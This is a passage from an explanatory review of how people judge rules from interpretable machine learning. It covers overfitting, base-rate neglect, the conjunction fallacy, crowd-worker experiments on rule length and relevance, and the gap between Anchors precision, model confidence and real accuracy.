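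With five conditions, there are 496,128 possible rules, each covering about 31 records. The chance that at least 25 of 31 random records are good is about 1 in 2,300. More than 200 of these rules should therefore have a confidence of at least 80%, although none would be right more than half the time on new records. A program that looked only for the highest confidence would choose rules like these, which is an example of overfitting, or learning accidental features of the data.

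Wilson intervals do not fully protect against this, because they assume the rule was chosen before anyone looked at the data. For a rule selected as the best of half a million candidates, even the lower limit may be too high.

Most rule learners favor simpler rules to limit overfitting, but their output can still include rules that cover very few cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues list 11 rules for poisonous mushrooms, all with 100% confidence. The first covers 2,160 mushrooms. Three others cover only four, three and one, not counting mushrooms that earlier rules already cover. A reader who looked only at confidence would consider all 11 equally good.

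Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that longer rules can fit the data more closely, so they tend to have higher confidence and lower support. A person who follows confidence and neglects the number of cases therefore tends to prefer the same rules as a program that overfits. Kliegr and colleagues conclude that having a person choose among a program's rules may not correct the program's mistakes.

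### Base rates, and whether support is one

A base rate is how common something is in a population. In a classic experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told participants the proportions of engineers and lawyers in a group, described a person drawn at random from it, and asked which profession the person belonged to. Participants relied mostly on the description and paid little attention to the proportions.

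Griffin and Tversky measured the effect with coins. They told 40 students the probability that a type of coin favored heads and then showed them the results of ten spins. Five heads and five tails are no evidence either way, so if 90% of such coins favored heads, the probability should have stayed at 90%, but the median judgement was 60%. When only 10% of the coins favored heads and nine of the ten spins were heads, the correct probability was 74%, but the median judgement was 85%. The students gave the base rate some weight, but less than half as much as they gave the spins.

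A rule's support does not correspond to the base rate, although Kliegr and colleagues say it does when they apply this research to rules. If it did, a person who looked at a rule's confidence and disregarded its support would be committing base-rate neglect. The base rate of a rule's conclusion is the share of all cases for which the conclusion is true. In the invented mushroom table, the base rate is 50%, while the rule about white veils and foul odors has a support of 5%.

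The base rate and a rule's support can also vary separately. If 1,494 of the 1,700 mushrooms outside the rule were poisonous, instead of 810, the base rate would rise to 88%, but the rule's support would still be 5% and its confidence 90%. Neglecting support is better described as insensitivity to sample size than as base-rate neglect.

Rule confidence already accounts for the base rate in the data. For a rule that predicts a mushroom is poisonous, Bayes' theorem multiplies the share of poisonous mushrooms that meet the rule's conditions (10%) by the base rate (50%), then divides by the share of all mushrooms that meet the conditions (5.6%), which gives a confidence of 90%. Readers can still neglect base rates, either by being impressed by 90% without asking how often the conclusion is true anyway, or by applying the figure to a population with a different base rate.

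Suppose that only 5% of the mushrooms in a forest are poisonous, and that the same proportions of poisonous and edible mushrooms meet the rule's conditions as in the table. Of 1,800 mushrooms, 90 would be poisonous, and 9 of these and 19 of the 1,710 edible ones would meet the conditions. The rule would be right for about 32% of the mushrooms it covered, not 90%.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) examined a related problem, in which a model learns from data with misleading base rates. In this preregistered online experiment, 46 people in the United Kingdom decided whether invented patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each patient, participants saw nonspecific symptoms, made a diagnosis,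 saw an AI system's diagnosis and could then change their own.

Each participant diagnosed 60 patients with each of two models. One model had learned from equal numbers of the three diseases, and the other from data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. The researchers selected the patients so that each model was right half the time. The preregistered results concern how well participants used the advice:

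| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong at first, AI right: participant switched to the right answer | 55% | 12% |
| Participant right at first, AI wrong: participant kept the right answer | 58% | 75% |

The analyses of base rates were exploratory because the researchers changed their methods after registering the study. The shift in the odds of diagnosing dengue rather than a cold after seeing advice was twice as favorable to dengue with the unbalanced model as with the balanced one. Participants also diagnosed dengue more often as they saw more patients, even before seeing the advice for a new patient. von Felten and colleagues conclude that the model's bias reinforced participants' base-rate neglect, but acknowledge that other biases, such as anchoring, could explain some of the pattern.

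The study may understate how much participants neglected base rates from the start. Before seeing advice, they chose dengue about 0.63 times as often as a cold, which von Felten and colleagues interpret as a sign that they considered dengue's rarity. But if the symptoms could fit any of the three diseases, participants should almost never have chosen one with six local cases in Europe. The p-values for the base-rate results are also probably too small, because each participant made 240 decisions and the analysis did not allow for differences between participants. The experiment suggests that repeated output from a model with skewed training data can change people's sense of what is common. It did not involve rules or rule confidence, so it gives only indirect evidence about them.

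### Reading a rule backwards

Confusion of the inverse means mistaking the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. A reader who makes this mistake reads a rule's confidence, Pr(head | body), as Pr(body | head), the share of cases with the conclusion that also meet the rule's conditions.

The invented mushroom rule catches a tenth of poisonous mushrooms, but such a reader would think it catches nearly all of them. The reader would also think that mushrooms outside the rule are fairly safe, although 810 of those 1,700, or 48%, are poisonous.

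The confusion is harmless when both probabilities are high. Kliegr and colleagues give the example "IF trunk THEN elephant", which is just as reliable when reversed, since nearly all elephants have trunks. They also cite an experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel on judging whether something belongs to a category. About half the participants mostly gave estimates that matched the inverse of the probability they had to judge.

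Doctors can make the same mistake with medical tests. In an example from von Felten and colleagues, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer and 990 of the 9,900 without it will test positive, so only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer. Some doctors put this figure at 80%, which is the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive.

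The rule "IF the mammogram is positive THEN the woman has cancer" would have a confidence of about 7% in such a population. Displaying that figure would spare readers the calculation that physicians get wrong, provided they understood it as the share of women with positive mammograms who have cancer, not the share of women with cancer who have positive mammograms. The display in the film-rule experiment made this fairly clear by spelling out the counts, but "confidence: 52%" alone is easier to misread.

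People can make a similar error by judging how well the evidence fits a conclusion without considering how well it fits the alternative. Griffin and Tversky told 50 students that half the coins of a certain foreign type land heads 60% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. After nine heads in 12 spins, the probability that the coin was a 60% coin was 99.8%, but the students' median judgement was 80%. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct probability fell to 72%, while the median judgement fell only to 75%. The students seem to have considered mainly whether nine heads were typical of a 60% coin. Likewise, someone who knows that many poisonous mushrooms smell foul may find it plausible that a foul smell indicates poison, without considering how many edible mushrooms also smell foul.

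### When it is reasonable to follow rule confidence

Preferring a rule with higher confidence is reasonable in itself, because confidence estimates the probability that the reader usually needs to know. The error is trusting percentages equally when they come from very different numbers of cases. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe heuristics such as representativeness as "highly economical and usually effective".

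If two rules cover the same number of cases, ranking them by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the lower end of the Wilson interval. Ignoring sample size also matters little when all the samples are large. With at least 1,000 cases per rule, the interval extends no more than about three percentage points either way, so a ten-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

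People do not completely ignore sample size. Griffin and Tversky describe a study by Kunda and Nisbett about two pupils who take weekly spelling tests. Participants estimated how likely the pupil with the better results so far was to do better again, given either one earlier test or twenty. Most participants (69%) correctly expected twenty tests to be a better guide than one.

The rule with the higher percentage can be the better bet even when it rests on a small sample. Ranking rules by the lower end of an interval is cautious, which makes sense for identifying poisonous mushrooms but less so for choosing a film. Someone who has to guess which rule will be right about the next case, and who initially considers every true rate equally likely, should add one success and one failure to each rule's record. The estimate for the rule with 9 out of 10 is then 10 out of 12, or 83%, and the estimate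 for the rule with 80 out of 100 is 81 out of 102, or 79%.

The order changes if past experience suggests that most such rules are right about half the time. If we represent that experience by adding five successes and five failures to each rule's record, the estimates become 14 out of 20, or 70%, and 85 out of 110, or 77%. The second calculation usually fits the reader's situation better when a program has searched thousands of candidate rules, most of them worthless, and displayed those with the highest confidence.

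## How a rule's length, wording and content affect its plausibility

People often find one rule more plausible than another even when the two perform about equally well and are shown without figures. In experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, workers tended to prefer the longer rule on two of four topics, and the rule with the most relevant-looking condition on three. Other researchers have found that people make fewer mistakes with smaller models, so people cannot always use a convincing rule well.

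### Longer rules

Designers often assume that short rules, which most learning programs favor, are easier to interpret. In Experiment 1, Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more plausible. Workers gave 1,002 judgements of the 158 pairs without seeing rule confidence or support. In the table, a positive tau means that the more conditions a rule had than the other rule in its pair, the more strongly workers tended to prefer it.

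| Topic | Pairs | Judgements | Tau between length and preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 (p < .001) |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 (p = .002) |
| Traffic deaths | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (p = .226) |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (p = .837) |

Workers did not prefer shorter rules on any topic. The preference for longer rules was clearest for mushrooms, where about 69% of comparisons between judgements, ignoring ties, supported a link between length and preference. But this result comes from only ten pairs of rules, each judged 25 times. In the extreme case where repeated judgements of a pair added no information, neither the mushroom nor the quality-of-living correlation would be statistically significant. The evidence is stronger than that, but another ten pairs might have given a rather different figure.

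Short and long rules can perform equally well because a dataset often offers many ways of picking out the same kind of case. For example, one program that learns rules to identify poisonous mushrooms looks for conditions that quickly exclude edible ones. Its rule has a single condition, a foul odor, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Another program gives more weight to keeping the poisonous mushrooms it already covers, so it adds several less restrictive conditions. Its first rule requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk, and it covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. *Cognitive biases and interpretability of inductively learnt rules* (Kliegr, 2018) uses a similar pair to illustrate the choice that workers faced.

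Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer mushroom rules look more convincing. They relate this to an old distinction in machine learning between discriminative and characteristic rules. "IF trunk THEN elephant" is discriminative because it distinguishes elephants from other animals but barely describes them. A characteristic rule lists the traits elephants share, such as being large, heavy and gray, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. The five-condition rule reads more like a description of a mushroom than the foul-odor rule, which only gives a test.

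Some doctors also seem to prefer explanations that include more information than is needed to make the diagnosis. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree because the rules were too short. The experts preferred a display that listed every attribute with its weight for or against the diagnosis. In later work by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible when the researchers added "supporting factors", which were attributes unnecessary to the rule but much more common in one group of patients than in the other.

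### Resemblance and the conjunction fallacy

Added detail can make a claim seem more probable when it is less probable. In the bank teller problem, participants read that Linda is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. This description fits a feminist bank teller better than a bank teller, so people who judge by representativeness think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Rating a combination of two things as more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

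The added detail has to fit the description, so length alone can't explain a longer option's appeal. Kliegr gave 150 CrowdFlower workers a version in which the longer option was a bank teller who is *not* active in the feminist movement. Only 32 of them (21%) chose it, whereas 68% chose the longer option in the original version.

Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that the same fallacy could lead people to prefer longer rules. In the Linda problem, the extra detail is part of the claim whose probability people are judging, so it can't make that claim more probable. In a rule, however, an extra condition is part of the body, and it can raise or lower the probability of the head given the body. Suppose that 80 of 100 foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous, and that 50 of the 100 have a white veil, of which 45 are poisonous. Adding the white veil to the rule would raise its confidence from 80%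 to 90%.

If someone assumes that rules have no exceptions, the longer rule is sometimes the logical choice. If all English-language films are bad, then all English-language films from 2010 are bad, but the reverse does not follow. The longer rule covers fewer films, so it is at least as likely to be true. This argument works only if the longer rule contains all the conditions of the shorter one. A rule about odor and a rule about veils, gills and rings do not share conditions in this way, so preferring either one does not violate probability theory, and Experiment 1 is evidence of a preference but not of a fallacy.

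Kliegr quotes a worker who preferred a mushroom rule with five conditions to one with a single condition, saying the longer rule gave "a much tighter definition of what would constitute a poisonous mushroom". The worker seems to have understood that each added condition makes a rule stricter.

### Reading "and" as a union

Other workers may have thought the opposite, because "and" in everyday English can join two groups instead of picking out their overlap. "He invited friends and colleagues to the party" does not mean that every guest was both a friend and a colleague. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that an extra condition makes it cover more mushrooms, when it covers fewer or the same number. The surveys discouraged this reading by specifying that the mushrooms or films met all the conditions "simultaneously", but some workers may have overlooked that.

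In Experiment 2, Fürnkranz and colleagues gave a second group of workers the same pairs of rules but added questions about "and" to the entry quiz. In each question, one rule had conditions that excluded each other, and workers had to prefer the other rule. Kliegr gives an example in which one rule required films to be religious horror films and based on children's books, while the other, the correct choice, required them to be LGBT-related American films and in English. This is an imperfect test of "and", because a religious horror film based on a children's book is unlikely but not impossible, and a worker could also have preferred the correct rule for an unrelated reason.

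| | Ordinary quiz | Quiz with questions on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of living: tau between length and preference | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Quality of living: candidates who failed the quiz | 11% | 31% |
| Mushrooms: tau between length and preference | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Mushrooms: candidates who failed the quiz | 13% | 44% |

The preference for longer rules disappeared for quality of living but remained significant for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misreading "and" explains part of the preference, and that something else must also contribute to it for mushrooms.

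The failure rates make this harder to interpret. The quiz could have taught workers the meaning of "and", because they saw the correct answer and an explanation after each question. It could also have removed people who differed in other ways, such as being less careful or patient. If similar people started both versions, the harder quiz removed about 36% of the mushroom workers who would have passed the ordinary one, and about 22% of those judging quality of living. US workers also gave a larger share of the judgements after the harder quiz than after the ordinary one, at 65% compared with 42% for mushrooms and 53% compared with 37% for quality of living.

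Removing workers could explain the whole drop in tau for mushrooms, but probably not for quality of living. This rough estimate treats a group's tau as the average of its members' values, which is only approximately true. To explain the whole drop, the removed workers would need to have had a tau of about 0.53 for mushrooms, which is possible, and about 1 for quality of living, which is the highest possible value. Teaching or chance probably contributed to the drop for quality of living.

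Chance may partly explain the lower correlations, because the analysis covers only the two topics on which workers had preferred longer rules in Experiment 1. Unusually high correlations are often partly luck, so a second group would probably have shown lower ones even with the same quiz. The drop of 0.09 for mushrooms could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people misread "and" in rules comes mainly from the quality-of-living topic, and it would be more convincing if the researchers had assigned workers to the two quizzes at random and had not excluded those who failed.

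### Conditions that seem relevant

Length may matter less than what the conditions are about. For Experiment 4, Fürnkranz and colleagues used other workers' ratings of single conditions, with about five ratings per condition. These workers rated, for example, whether an Academy Award nomination suggests a good or a bad film. For each pair of rules in Experiment 1, the researchers compared workers' preferences with the average rating of each rule's conditions and with the rating of its most relevant condition.

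| Topic | Tau with average relevance | Tau with highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of living | 0.29 (p < .001) | 0.31 (p < .001) |
| Films | 0.15 (p = .012) | 0.22 (p < .001) |
| Mushrooms | −0.19 (p < .001) | 0.11 (p = .037) |
| Traffic deaths | 0.04 (p = .311) | 0.01 (p = .797) |

Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that a single condition can be enough to make a rule plausible if people consider it relevant. Separate ratings of whole attributes, such as odor or cap shape, gave a similar result for mushrooms, with a tau of 0.27 for the highest relevance and −0.11 for the average. For traffic deaths, neither kind of rating was clearly related to preference. Most conditions in the traffic rules were groups of countries, which can be statistically related to accidents without seeming to cause them. For example, one rule predicted a low risk of traffic accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking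 countries established in 2006.

The results for the highest rating are partly a by-product of length, because a rule with more conditions has more chances to include one with a high rating. If ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single condition would have an average rating of 0.5, while the highest of five would average 0.83. Workers who only liked long mushroom rules would therefore also seem to like rules with one very relevant condition. They might also seem to dislike a high average rating, because a short rule can consist of one strong condition, such as a foul odor, while a long rule's average is lowered by its weaker conditions. The film results are better evidence that content matters, because length had no effect there and both correlations are positive.

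Kliegr describes an "averaging heuristic", in which people estimate the probability that two independent events will both happen as the average of their separate probabilities. For events with probabilities of 90% and 50%, this gives 70% instead of the correct 45%. If readers judged rules in a similar way, adding a weak condition to a strong one would make the rule less plausible. The ratings for quality of living and films are compatible with averaging, but the preference for mushroom rules with a lower average is not.

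The weak evidence effect occurs when evidence for a conclusion makes people believe it less than if they had received no evidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a forensic science experiment by Martire and others, in which participants who received weak evidence of a defendant's guilt tended to treat it as evidence of innocence. This may happen because people focus on the weak evidence and forget other grounds for the conclusion. For example, a rule that predicts a bad rating because a film is in English could lead readers to think the film is probably fine, if they take that to be the only reason for the prediction.

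Experiment 4 can't show whether this happens with rules. Its workers only chose between rules, so it didn't measure how likely they thought the conclusion was without any rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the experiment as a precursor to a study of the weak evidence effect. Such a study would need to ask some people how likely a film is to be bad without giving them a reason, and others after giving them one weak reason.

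Readers might also value a condition that adds nothing. Information bias is the tendency to want or value more information even when it can't help with the decision. Kliegr tested for this with another version of the bank teller problem, about Jenny instead of Linda. One option said that Jenny was a bank cashier, and another said that she was a bank teller and that it was not known whether she was active in the feminist movement. Of 150 workers, 75 chose the option with the unknown detail, 37 chose the plain option, and 38 chose a third option, that she was not active in the movement. When Kliegr swapped the job descriptions, the option with the unknown detail still beat the plain one by 65 to 41.

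Kliegr came to favor another explanation for this result, which had looked like information bias. Workers may have taken the plain option to mean that Jenny was a bank worker and *not* a feminist because the other option mentioned feminism. Earlier research by Sides and others had found that people read such options this way. Similarly, a rule about English-language films could seem to exclude films from 2010 when it appears next to a rule about English-language films from 2010. If so, some preferences in the rule experiments may be due to the comparison and would not appear if people judged each rule separately.

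### Familiar conditions and conditions that belong together

People may also prefer rules with conditions they recognize. In Experiment 5, Fürnkranz and colleagues tried to apply this recognition heuristic to rules. They estimated how well known each condition was from the PageRank of matching Wikipedia articles, a score that is high when many well-connected articles link to an article. Mushroom conditions had no matching articles, so the experiment covered only the other three topics.

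None of the correlations differed significantly from zero. For the average PageRank of a rule's conditions, tau was 0.01 for quality of living, 0.03 for traffic deaths and −0.12 for films. For the highest PageRank, the values were 0.07, 0.05 and −0.07. The average PageRank result for films came closest to significance (p = .051), but it was opposite to the expected direction, as workers leaned toward the rule with less prominent conditions.

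Familiarity may still affect plausibility despite this result. PageRank measures links between articles, not what crowd workers know, and the instructions invited workers to look up unclear conditions on Wikipedia. Most people also recognize both "English-language films" and "horror films from 2000", even though one article is more prominent, so the heuristic would not apply. Even when a reader recognizes only one condition, it isn't obvious why that should affect plausibility. A city's fame is a clue to its size, but a well-known attribute doesn't necessarily predict film ratings better.

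A rule's plausibility could also depend on how its conditions relate to each other. Fürnkranz and colleagues had the impression from the Explain-a-LOD ratings that people trust a rule more when its conditions belong to the same subject, which they call semantic coherence. They expect readers to accept that a city has a high quality of living if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers, but to find the rule less plausible if airlines founded in the city replace the publishers.

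When several rules fit the data equally well, a program can choose one whose conditions seem to belong together. In French unemployment data, for example, rules that combined latitude with longitude, area with population, or latitude with population all separated mainland France from its overseas departments, so a program could choose one of the first two. Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen built such a program in 2014, using a database of word meanings to measure how closely attributes were related. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that its rules were more coherent and not much less accurate.

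Kliegr points out that psychological findings conflict on whether coherence makes an explanation more convincing. Related words are easier to process, and people tend to like what they process easily. But people also find varied evidence stronger than uniform evidence. For example, learning that hippopotamuses and hamsters both need vitamin K for their livers seems a better reason to think that all mammals do than learning that hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses both need it. A rule with closely related conditions might therefore be easy to understand but seem to rest on a single piece of evidence. Kliegr concludes that the question needs experiments.

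### When smaller models work better

Several studies have found that smaller models are easier for people to use. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Huysmans and others (2011) found that people using larger models gave fewer correct answers, took longer and felt less certain. Piltaver and others (2016) found a clear relationship between size and ease of use for decision trees. These studies mainly measured comprehensibility, while Experiment 1 measured plausibility. The results are compatible, because a person can make more mistakes with a long rule and still find it more convincing.

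A short rule can also be hard to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate this with a joke by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver is told to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents.

Prior knowledge may affect which size people prefer. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students compared models on two topics. They found larger models more understandable for labor contracts, which the researchers expected them to know something about, but preferred smaller models for prescribing contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help people who know the subject and burden those who don't. Experiment 1 doesn't fit this explanation well, since workers' preference for long rules was strongest for mushrooms, and few of them can have been mushroom experts. But the students compared whole models and judged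 how understandable they were, not how plausible.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared how people reason with decision trees, which they call rules, and with lists of numerical weights showing how much each attribute counts toward a prediction. First, 24 students thought aloud while using both. Another 340 participants then used rules, weights or a mixture to predict a model's output or to find a change that would reverse it. The models classified wines and mushrooms, using six attributes for each.

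Weights helped most with wine, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relation between attributes and output was less linear. Participants made more errors when they had to remember the rules than when they could read them, while weights were easier to recall. To follow a tree, people had to compare an attribute with a threshold, choose a branch and repeat until they reached an answer. One student used a threshold of 0.56 instead of the correct 0.72.

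Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of this reasoning that treats each attribute, threshold, branch and final answer as a separate memory. This implies that mistakes accumulate as the path gets longer. If a person has a 95% chance of recalling each item, the chance of recalling all of them is 81% for a path with one condition (four items) and 44% for a path with five conditions (16 items).

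Students using weights often avoided such long calculations by ignoring attributes with small effects, and some looked only at the most influential one. This resembles the finding that one relevant condition can make a rule plausible. However, the students were predicting a model's output, not rating explanations, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" in the think-aloud study to limit the influence of prior knowledge. Their results therefore concern how people use an explanation and give no direct evidence about which kind people find more plausible.

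### Fitting rules to a user's vocabulary

Despite the null result of Experiment 5, some researchers have built the recognition heuristic into a program. *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* (2025) presents CoRIfEE-Pref, which rewrites rules in terms that a particular user prefers. The program needs a set of rules from existing models, a network of related concepts, and a weight for each concept, between 0 and 1, that represents how much the user likes it. The network might link "PhD" to the broader concept "higher education", and "65 hours a week" to "overtime".

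For each condition, the program finds the version with the highest weight, then averages these weights across the rule. In the paper's example, a general user's highest weights are 0.9 for "higher education" and 0.85 for "overtime", which average 0.875. An expert's are 0.7 for "PhD" and 0.9 for the exact number of hours, which average 0.8. The program multiplies this average by a measure of the rule's predictive quality and keeps rules whose product reaches a set minimum.

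Because of this multiplication, familiar words can make up for weaker predictions. The example rule has a predictive quality of 0.83, so its score for the general user is 0.83 × 0.875, or about 0.73. A rule with a predictive quality of 0.75 would score higher if the user gave all its terms a weight of 1. The program limits this effect by first requiring a rule confidence of at least 70% and coverage of at least half of the relevant cases.

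In tests on five datasets, including heart disease and income, the rewritten rules matched the intended user's preferences better than the original rules did, with slightly lower accuracy. However, no real users took part, and ChatGPT supplied the preference weights by playing two roles, such as a medical expert and a patient. The test measured success with the same weights the program used to choose its wording, so an improvement was almost guaranteed. The results show that the program works as intended, but not that people find the rewritten rules more familiar, clearer or more plausible.

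*Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* warns that highly personalized explanations could hide important details or reinforce existing biases. Changing the vocabulary can also change what a rule claims. Replacing "PhD" with "higher education" broadens the rule to include many people without a PhD and may change its confidence. Even if the broader rule is accurate, it no longer states the condition the original model used. A patient might prefer a simple phrase to a technical description of an abnormal heart tracing, but would then not learn which abnormality had affected the prediction.

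## What different confidence figures measure

A percentage beside an explanation rule can measure at least four different things. Suppose a program uses the rule "IF odor is foul THEN poisonous" to explain why a model classified a mushroom as poisonous. The figures below are invented, but all could be correct for the same rule and mushroom.

| Question | How to find the answer | Figure |
|---|---|---|
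| How often is the rule right in the data? | Count how many of the recorded foul-smelling mushrooms were poisonous | 62% |
| How often does the rule reproduce the model's output? | Count how many foul-smelling mushrooms the model classifies as poisonous | 95% |
| How sure is the model of this prediction? | Look up the probability the model gives for this mushroom | 57% |
| How stable is the explanation? | Run the explanation program 20 times with different settings and count how often it gives this rule | 40% |

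People use "confidence" for several of these. Alibi's *Anchors*, a software documentation page, describes the method's rules as conditions that "ensure a certain prediction with a high degree of confidence". The phrase refers to how reliably the model gives the same prediction when those conditions hold, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model assigns the prediction a high probability, or that the prediction is probably right.

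### Agreement with the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a method that explains one prediction at a time. Let *f* be the model and *x* the case to explain. A rule *A* whose conditions *x* meets is an "anchor" if its precision reaches a set minimum τ:

precision(*A*) = E[1 if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise 0] ≥ τ

Here *z* is a randomly altered version of *x* that still meets the rule's conditions, and E is the average over all such versions. Precision is therefore the share of altered cases for which the model gives the same output as it does for *x*. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ at 95%. The formula does not use the true class of a case. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls the same quantity "local sufficiency" and treats it as a measure of faithfulness.

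For example, a model classifies the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the candidate rule is that it does so when a review contains "not" and "bad". The program keeps those two words, replaces other words with similar ones of the same part of speech, and checks whether the model still classifies the review as positive. With tabular data, it keeps the values named in the rule and samples the others from real records.

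An anchor's coverage is the probability that a randomly altered case meets its conditions, so it is a share rather than a count. *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski, 2024) defines coverage differently again, as the share of cases in the class the rule predicts that meet the rule's conditions. The invented rule about white veils and foul odors covers 100 of 1,800 mushrooms, including 90 of the 900 poisonous ones. Its coverage is 100 as a count, 5.6% as a share of all the mushrooms, and 10% by Kozielski and colleagues' definition.

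Nobody can check every possible altered case, so Anchors estimates precision by sampling. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and creates candidates by adding one condition that is true of *x*. For each candidate, it generates altered cases, runs the model on them and calculates upper and lower bounds for the precision. It takes more samples for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, keeps the best ten, and adds another condition to each. A candidate counts as an anchor once its lower bound exceeds 95%. If several qualify, the program returns the one with the greatest coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022), which analyzes Anchors for text, reports that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

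Anchors sets its bounds so that an accepted rule has at least a 95% chance of having a precision of at least 95%. If the model repeats its output for 97 of 100 altered cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 92% to 99%, so the rule can't be accepted because the lower end is below 95%. With 970 of 1,000, the interval runs from 95.7% to 97.9%. (Anchors uses a different formula, but on the same principle.) Anchors can always generate more cases, but a rule learned from data can't gain evidence this way, because its coverage depends on how many cases somebody has recorded. Extra samples make the estimate of agreement more exact, but they don't show whether the model is right.

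The estimate also applies only to the kind of altered cases the program generates. Ribeiro and colleagues checked it on real test records with three datasets and three types of model, and average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, close to the intended level. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024), however, reports that Anchors rules had larger precision errors than a competing method's on every dataset, partly because a rule's conclusion sometimes differed from the model's prediction for the case the rule was supposed to explain.

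High precision is useful to someone who wants to predict a model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had studied machine learning to make such predictions, but only when they felt very confident. On income data, students who had seen one anchor predicted 43% of cases and were right every time. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, a method that gives each feature a weight, predicted 89% of cases and were right on 68% of those. After a second explanation, accuracy was similar, at 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME.

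### From agreement to truth

An anchor can describe a model accurately and still be absurd as a statement about the world. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples is a system that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. The anchor for its answer to "What animal is featured in this picture?" was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to variants of the question that asked about a floor or a toenail. The rule "IF the question contains 'what' THEN the answer is 'dog'" has high precision because the system does behave this way.

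To know how often a rule is right, a reader also needs to know how often the model is right in the cases the rule covers. Suppose there are two classes and, in the cases a rule covers, the rule agrees with the model 95% of the time and the model is right 60% of the time. The rule could be right in as few as 55% of those cases, if the model is right whenever the two disagree, or as many as 65%, if the model is wrong whenever they disagree.

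| Out of 100 covered cases | Model right whenever they disagree | Model wrong whenever they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| They agree and both are right | 55 | 60 |
| They agree and both are wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Only the model is right | 5 | 0 |
| Only the rule is right | 0 | 5 |
| **Rule right in total** | **55** | **65** |

The rule is therefore right in 55% to 65% of the cases it covers. A reader who takes "95%" to mean that the rule is almost always right expects 5 errors in 100 cases, but there are 35 to 45.

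A model's overall accuracy does not show how accurate it is on the cases a particular rule covers. For example, if a rule covers 5% of cases and the model is right for only 60% of them, the model can still reach 90% overall by being right for about 92% of the rest. A display would need to give the model's accuracy on the covered cases or show how often the rule itself was right.

Readers can't tell from the word "precision" alone whether a figure measures how often a rule's predictions match the recorded classes or how often they match a model's outputs. Kozielski and colleagues calculate both with the same formula. They use the recorded classes for rules learned from the original data, and the model's outputs for rules that imitate a model.

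Agreement is also an incomplete measure of faithfulness. Kozielski and colleagues point out that a model and the rules imitating it may make the same decisions using different features. To their knowledge, nobody had investigated whether the two made their decisions on the same basis. Their program therefore uses a ranking of the features that matter most to the model to guide its choice of conditions for the rules.

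### The model's confidence in its own prediction

Agreement depends only on which class the model predicts, so a prediction made with 51% model confidence counts as much as one made with 99%. In an example from the income data, Ribeiro and colleagues report that the model gave a married blue-collar worker a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction had nine conditions, including age, education, occupation and country. If the anchor met the program's usual threshold, a display could have shown "95%" beside a prediction made with only 57% model confidence.

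*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) addresses this problem for logic-based explanations, which list feature values that guarantee the model's output. Every possible case with those values gets the same class, so the agreement is 100%. A program proves this from the model's structure instead of estimating it from samples. The model's confidence can still vary widely among the covered cases. In one of the paper's illustrations, two irises have the same petal length and width, which guarantee that the model classifies both as *setosa*, but its confidence is 98% for one flower and 51% for the other.

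They propose reporting the lowest model confidence among all cases that fit an explanation. Their models are boosted trees, which add up numbers from many decision trees to get a score *S*, then convert it into a probability for the positive class:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*S*))

In a small example with two trees, a petal width of 1.9 guarantees the class *setosa*, which is the negative class. The score is −5 or −3, depending on the petal length, so the model's confidence in *setosa* is either 99.3% or 95.3%. The explanation therefore guarantees a confidence of at least 95.3%.

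A user can also set a minimum model confidence in advance. The program starts with all the feature values of the case and tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, a solver finds the lowest confidence the model could have in any case that matches the remaining values. If this meets the minimum, the feature stays out. Otherwise the program puts it back. The program doesn't need to try that feature again later, because removing more features can only add matching cases, which can't raise the lowest confidence.

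Chagas and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The table gives averages for cases that the models classified as positive. The strictest setting required the guaranteed score to be at least 75% of the score of the case being explained.

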